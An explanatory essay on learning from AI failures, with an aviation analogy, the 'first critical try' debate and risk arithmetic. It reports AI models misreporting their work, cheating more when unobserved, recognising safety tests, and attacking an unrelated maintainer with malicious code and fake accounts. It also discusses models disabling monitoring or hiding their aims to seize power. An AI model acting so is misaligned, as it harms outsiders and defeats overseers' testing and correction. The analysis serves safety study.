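The MAX crashes were easy to connect because both aircraft dived soon after take-off while their pilots fought to raise the nose. Regulators grounded the type worldwide after the second crash. Claude's users had no common pattern like this to report. A shared fault in an AI model can therefore last longer than the MAX's did, even if far more people encounter it.

A fault in a shared AI model can also affect many people much more quickly than a fault in an aircraft design. Sensors on different aircraft usually fail at different times, which is why months passed between the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes and regulators had a chance to act after the first. The trigger for a fault in an AI model may reach every user on the same day, for example when the developer connects the model to a new tool. A published method for getting around the model's safeguards could spread almost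 as fast.

### One repair and one set of records

Sharing a model also makes a fault easier to repair. Airlines had to update the software on thousands of separate A320s, while the developer of a hosted model can protect every user by changing one service. Correcting the model's weights in effect retrains every copy the developer controls, whereas retraining one pilot doesn't correct the same misunderstanding in others.

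Even a central repair can take time. Anthropic fixed its routing fault on 4 September 2025 but did not finish rolling out the fix to all its platforms until 18 September. A bad repair also reaches everyone, which is a good reason to introduce repairs in stages too, unless the fault is so dangerous that waiting would be worse. The late-August change that exposed the third fault was an attempt to improve the software.

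Central records can also reveal patterns that no user sees. OpenAI found that GPT-5.1 sometimes used a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. A user who got the right answer would have had little reason to complain. When OpenAI later replayed conversations from before the release, an automated check of the responses detected the behaviour, so the company could have known about it before launch.

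Such a search can be done without exposing everything people write. Suppose users complain about 1% of normal conversations and 5% of faulty ones, and a fault affects 0.8% of all conversations, as Anthropic's first fault initially did. The overall complaint rate would rise from 1% to only about 1.03%. An analyst would need about 1.5 million conversations from before the fault began, and as many from after, to have an 80% chance of confirming that rise.

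If the records show which server handled each conversation, she can compare the faulty servers with the others. About 280 conversations from each group would be enough, and she would not have to read any of them. She would need more conversations if she compared many groups of servers, because some groups would look bad by chance. A developer could reduce that problem by first checking the servers, versions and tools it had changed most recently.

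## Failures that allow no second try

A developer can repair a shared model quickly after it fails because the developer and nearly all of the model's users are still there. Airlines can likewise improve after a crash because investigators and other crews are still there to learn from it. The debate over releasing ever more capable AI is partly about whether its worst failures would leave anyone able to learn from them and make repairs.

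### The case for learning by release

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made the optimistic case in a 2023 TIME interview, *Yann LeCun*. He was answering the claim that a slightly flawed superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would take over the world as soon as someone switched it on. He compared this to building the first transatlantic jet in 1960, putting a thousand people in it untested, and hoping it didn't blow up. He said that nobody would be so stupid, and that airliners became very safe through decades of fine-tuning. He added that anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to fail, but designing a reliable one takes real expertise.

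TIME's editors added a note saying that this trial and error had killed thousands of passengers. That doesn't refute LeCun, because engineers were still there to study each crash and improve other aircraft. But his comparison holds only if people survive the failures along the way and tolerate them. LeCun also said that nobody yet had a good design for a superintelligent system, so his comparison is a forecast of how engineers will proceed, not evidence that they can. He expects them to hard-wire objectives that the system can't violate, and thinks that choosing these is somewhat like writing laws for people. Laws work partly because the police can catch people who break them, and it is unclear whether anyone could catch a superintelligence.

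OpenAI uses a similar argument to defend iterative deployment. The company used to expect a sudden jump from AI that solves toy problems to AI that changes the world. If that were right, developers could only practise for the jump by treating weak systems with more caution than they seemed to need, which is why OpenAI at first withheld its early language model GPT-2. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and thinks it can learn from each one how to make the next one safe. The most relevant reason here comes from an earlier statement, in which OpenAI said it hoped to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios by deploying weaker versions first.

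OpenAI accepts that this approach has limits. It calls lessons from earlier models useful but not definitive for later ones. If a model became too dangerous to release, the company might test it only in secure settings, restrict it to trusted users, or release tools the AI had developed instead of the AI itself. OpenAI said in the earlier statement that the harms of continuous deployment could come to outweigh the benefits, and that it would then change its plans significantly. It relies on its own rules for judging dangerous capabilities to recognise when that has happened, and it has a reason to recognise it late because it earns money from releases.

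### What a failure costs

In 2025 airlines had one fatal accident per 4.8 million flights. Suppose people have 1.2 billion conversations a week with one AI model, and it fails at the same rate. The number of failures each week would be

1,200,000,000 / 4,800,000 = 250

A failure rate that is excellent for an airline can be trivial or appalling for an AI model, depending on how much harm each failure does. If a model failed 13,000 times a year, hardly anyone would mind if each failure was a wrong train time, but if each one killed a person, the failures would cause 33 times as many deaths as airline accidents did in 2025.

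Both of these losses are bounded, meaning that each failure does limited harm and leaves people able to correct the model. If the developer halved the failure rate after every failure, ten failures would make the model about a thousand times safer. An unbounded loss, such as an AI killing everyone or permanently taking control from them, would leave the developer no chance to learn from the failure and reduce the rate.

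For a loss of that kind, what matters is the chance of getting through the year without a single failure. If each of N conversations has an independent probability p of causing the catastrophe, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

When this is small, it is close to Np. At 1.2 billion conversations a week, N is about 62 billion a year, so keeping the yearly chance below 1% requires

p < 0.01 / 62,000,000,000 ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻¹³

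That rate is about 1.6 in 10 trillion, over a million times lower than the airlines' rate. By the rule of three, it would take about 300 years of conversations without a catastrophe to demonstrate it.

Even a 1% chance of catastrophe each year is a lax standard. Over 50 years it would add up to about 40%. If the catastrophe killed everyone, that yearly risk would amount to over 80 million deaths a year on average, more than now occur from all causes.

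The calculation assumes that conversations fail independently, which is doubtful because all conversations with one version share the same weights. Suppose one release in a thousand has a fault that causes a catastrophe in one of every 10 million conversations, and the other releases are safe. The average rate is then one in 10 billion, about 600 times the limit above. If conversations failed independently at that rate, a catastrophe within a year would be almost certain. But a company that made ten releases a year would face only about a 1% chance, because in most years none of the ten would have the fault. The company's target is then a risk of 1 in 1,000 per release. No company makes enough releases to demonstrate that it meets this target, although it sounds much easier to reach than the limit above.

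Both versions of the calculation also assume that failures happen at random. An AI that could tell when a harmful act would succeed might behave well until then, so its failures would mostly occur when nobody could correct them.

### Before and After

Yudkowsky and Soares base their argument on that possibility. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, divides the development of AI into two periods. In the first, "Before," AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction. In the second, "After," one AI or a group of them could kill everyone if they preferred to. Developers have to align AI, or make it reliably act as people intend, during the first period, and the alignment has to last into the second. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) calls the move from one period to the other the "first critical try." More generally,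 a first critical try is the first use of a system in conditions where failure would prevent any later attempt.

Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of people who are thinking of making their co-worker Bob dictator of their country. They could first make him mock dictator of a town to see whether he abuses his power. But the townspeople would be watching him and could still beat him up or refuse him the job, so his good behaviour there would be weak evidence about what he would do once he could order the army to intimidate parliament.

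Developers could try to make the test more realistic by tricking an AI into believing it could seize power, and training it not to. Yudkowsky and Soares object that this works only on an AI weak enough to be fooled. Developers could also examine an AI's internal workings to predict what it would do with a real opportunity. That would require a theory of how an AI's thinking changes as it becomes more capable, and the first full test of the theory would be the critical try itself. Newton's mechanics made superb predictions, with small exceptions such as the orbit of Mercury, but it would give the wrong course for a spacecraft travelling to a distant planet at close to the speed of light.

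Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody can safely test an AI under the conditions that matter most. But engineers constantly sell products that work in places where nobody tested them, so the lack of a test doesn't mean the AI will probably fail. Yudkowsky and Soares also need to explain why this particular change of conditions is dangerous, and the example of Bob gives an explanation. An AI with bad goals has a reason to behave well only while people can still correct it.

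### Two probes that nobody could reach

Losing a space probe is a purer example of a failure that allows no second try than losing a shuttle. Technicians could inspect a shuttle after it landed, and NASA flew the remaining shuttles again after losing Challenger and Columbia. But nobody can inspect a probe that has stopped transmitting on the way to Mars. Yudkowsky's 2026 essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) describes two such losses.

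Viking 1 landed on Mars in 1976 and was still sending back pictures and weather data six years later, when its batteries were wearing out. Engineers could change its software by radio, and in November 1982 they sent new instructions for charging the batteries. These overwrote the data that kept the antenna pointing at Earth, so the lander could no longer receive updates and the engineers could not correct the mistake.

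Mudgway (1983) explains in *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission* that the lander had become more fragile over time. One of its two radio receivers had failed, and the other worked only through the antenna that had to be pointed at Earth. In January 1982, to prepare for the loss of the second receiver, engineers gave the lander a program that would make it start transmitting unprompted if it heard nothing from Earth for about two months. But it would transmit through the same antenna, so a pointing error could make the backup fail as well.

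Engineers calculated where the Viking 1 lander's antenna might be pointing and sent commands at high power for months. JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983) reports that they planned to listen on 5 May for the lander's first unprompted transmission. They never regained contact. The mission, which NASA had expected to continue until 1994, ended about twelve years early because of an update meant to prolong it.

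AI companies could lose the ability to withdraw a model in the same way that engineers lost contact with Viking 1. An update might accidentally disable the monitoring that tells staff when to withdraw a model. A capable model might also disable that monitoring deliberately, a risk Viking 1's engineers did not face.

The second probe, Mars Observer, cost $813 million. NASA launched it in September 1992 and lost contact 330 days later, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. According to the leading explanation, which Yudkowsky gives, fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during the flight, collected in the feed lines and exploded when controllers prepared to use the engine. NASA could test the probe in a vacuum chamber on Earth, but could not reproduce eleven months of slow leakage in weightlessness. It also had experience from earlier probes and an excellent understanding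 of the physics. Yudkowsky thinks this knowledge is why the mission almost worked, and that AI companies understand their models far less well than NASA understood its valves.

He chose two failures, but both Viking landers reached the surface of Mars safely at the first attempt, and Viking 1 worked for six years after its main mission ended. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has analysed the idea of a first critical try, cites the Moon landing as another complicated project that people got right the first time. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers sometimes manage this, but only with robust tools and strong theories, which they say AI researchers lack. A count of how often first tries succeed in poorly understood fields would be more useful than either side's examples.

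### Whether enough can be learned beforehand

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, agrees in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try. He says Yudkowsky often conflates this with the claim that they can't learn from experiments and failures before then, which Christiano rejects. Researchers can already study small-scale models of alignment failures, for example. He expects developers to keep training AI as its abilities gradually increase, so that no method has to work across one enormous jump in ability. He also expects AI to speed up alignment research considerably before it becomes catastrophically dangerous.

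Christiano concedes that, although failures usually force people to solve technical problems, a company can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment. Aircraft makers have less freedom, because an airliner that keeps crashing soon loses its customers. An AI that would misbehave only when it could get away with it might be very profitable until it had that chance.

Carlsmith also thinks developers can learn from failures that fall short of catastrophe, for example by catching an AI trying to seize power. He would also like to avoid some critical tries by keeping the rest of the world strong enough that no single AI could overpower it. He thinks it would be harder to guard against many AIs acting together, because people would probably be relying on some of those AIs to restrain the others.

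Yudkowsky denies ever saying that nothing can be learned beforehand. NASA learned a great deal from earlier probes, but not enough to get Mars Observer into orbit. The dispute is therefore about how much can be learned, and a commenter on his essay objects that its arguments can't settle how much of what researchers learn from weaker AIs will still apply to stronger ones. That objection seems right, because the loss of two probes shows that careful preparation can fall short, but not how far short it will fall with AI.

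Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment, expects many more warnings than Yudkowsky does. In *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* he argues that AI's abilities grow continuously and that different skills pass human level at different times. There should be many models between one that leaks private data and one that could kill everyone, with progressively larger failures. If developers still ended in disaster, he writes, they would have "had many shots and missed them all".

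A reply under Barak's post points out that however gradual the change is, it still goes from failures that people can learn from to failures that kill them. Yudkowsky's essay makes the same point with the fall of France in 1940. German troops crossed the border one battalion after another, and French soldiers had many chances to fight them, but France lost the war before it had time to use what it was learning to rebuild its defences.

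Barak answers that a disaster without warning would require something very strange. Generations of models would have to hide their aims perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else, and each would have to wait so that a later one could act. Another commenter replies with a case where part of this is easier than it sounds. Suppose AIs above a certain level of ability can reliably hide bad intentions, but a takeover becomes possible only far above that level. Researchers could then study only the AIs that hide them badly, and those may differ in important ways from the ones that hide them well.

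The incidents of 2026 fit Barak's prediction in one respect. Agents escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems, and people found out while the damage was still limited. But an AI that had successfully hidden its aims would not be among the known incidents. Barak also admits that people might explain the warnings away. NASA did this with foam strikes for twenty years, even though no adversary was trying to mislead it.

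### Tests that a model can recognise

For lessons from weaker AIs to apply to stronger ones, tests must at least show how a model behaves when it thinks the situation is real. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

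A model can suspect that it is being tested and still behave as it would anywhere else. But a tester who can't assume this has much less evidence than the number of tests would imply. If a model behaves well in all of 1,000 test cases, the rule of three puts its failure rate below 0.3%. But if it suspected a test in 960 of them, only the other 40 clearly show how it behaves when it takes a situation to be real, and they rule out only a failure rate above 7.5%. Even 40 may be too many, since a model could suspect a test without putting the thought into words.

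There is some evidence that models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The same line made almost no difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. A developer who relied only on the runs with that line would have underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating by a factor of about five. The experiment took only a couple of days and the comparison covers a single task, so peralice rightly calls the findings very tentative.

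The problem extends beyond one company. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models. For example, DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional.

Developers can partly avoid the problem by replaying real conversations, as OpenAI does, because models rarely recognise these as tests. But ordinary conversations don't give a model the chance to overpower anyone. To find out what a model would do with that chance, a developer has to invent a scenario, which the model can much more easily recognise as a test.

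A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people who had nothing to do with the evaluation. AISI (2026), which was running it, says the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The attack caused no real-world harm.

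*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies did similar things, though to a lesser degree.

A model that suspects it is being tested can behave better than it otherwise would because it thinks someone is watching, or behave worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. Wrongly believing that nobody can get hurt could be disastrous on a first critical try. A model that had only met invented opportunities to seize power might mistake a real one for another test.

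Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thought the situation was simulated. Good behaviour deserves less weight if the model suspected a test. Testers could report those good results separately from the rest, so that a company deciding on a release would know if, say, only forty of its thousand good results came from tests the model didn't suspect.
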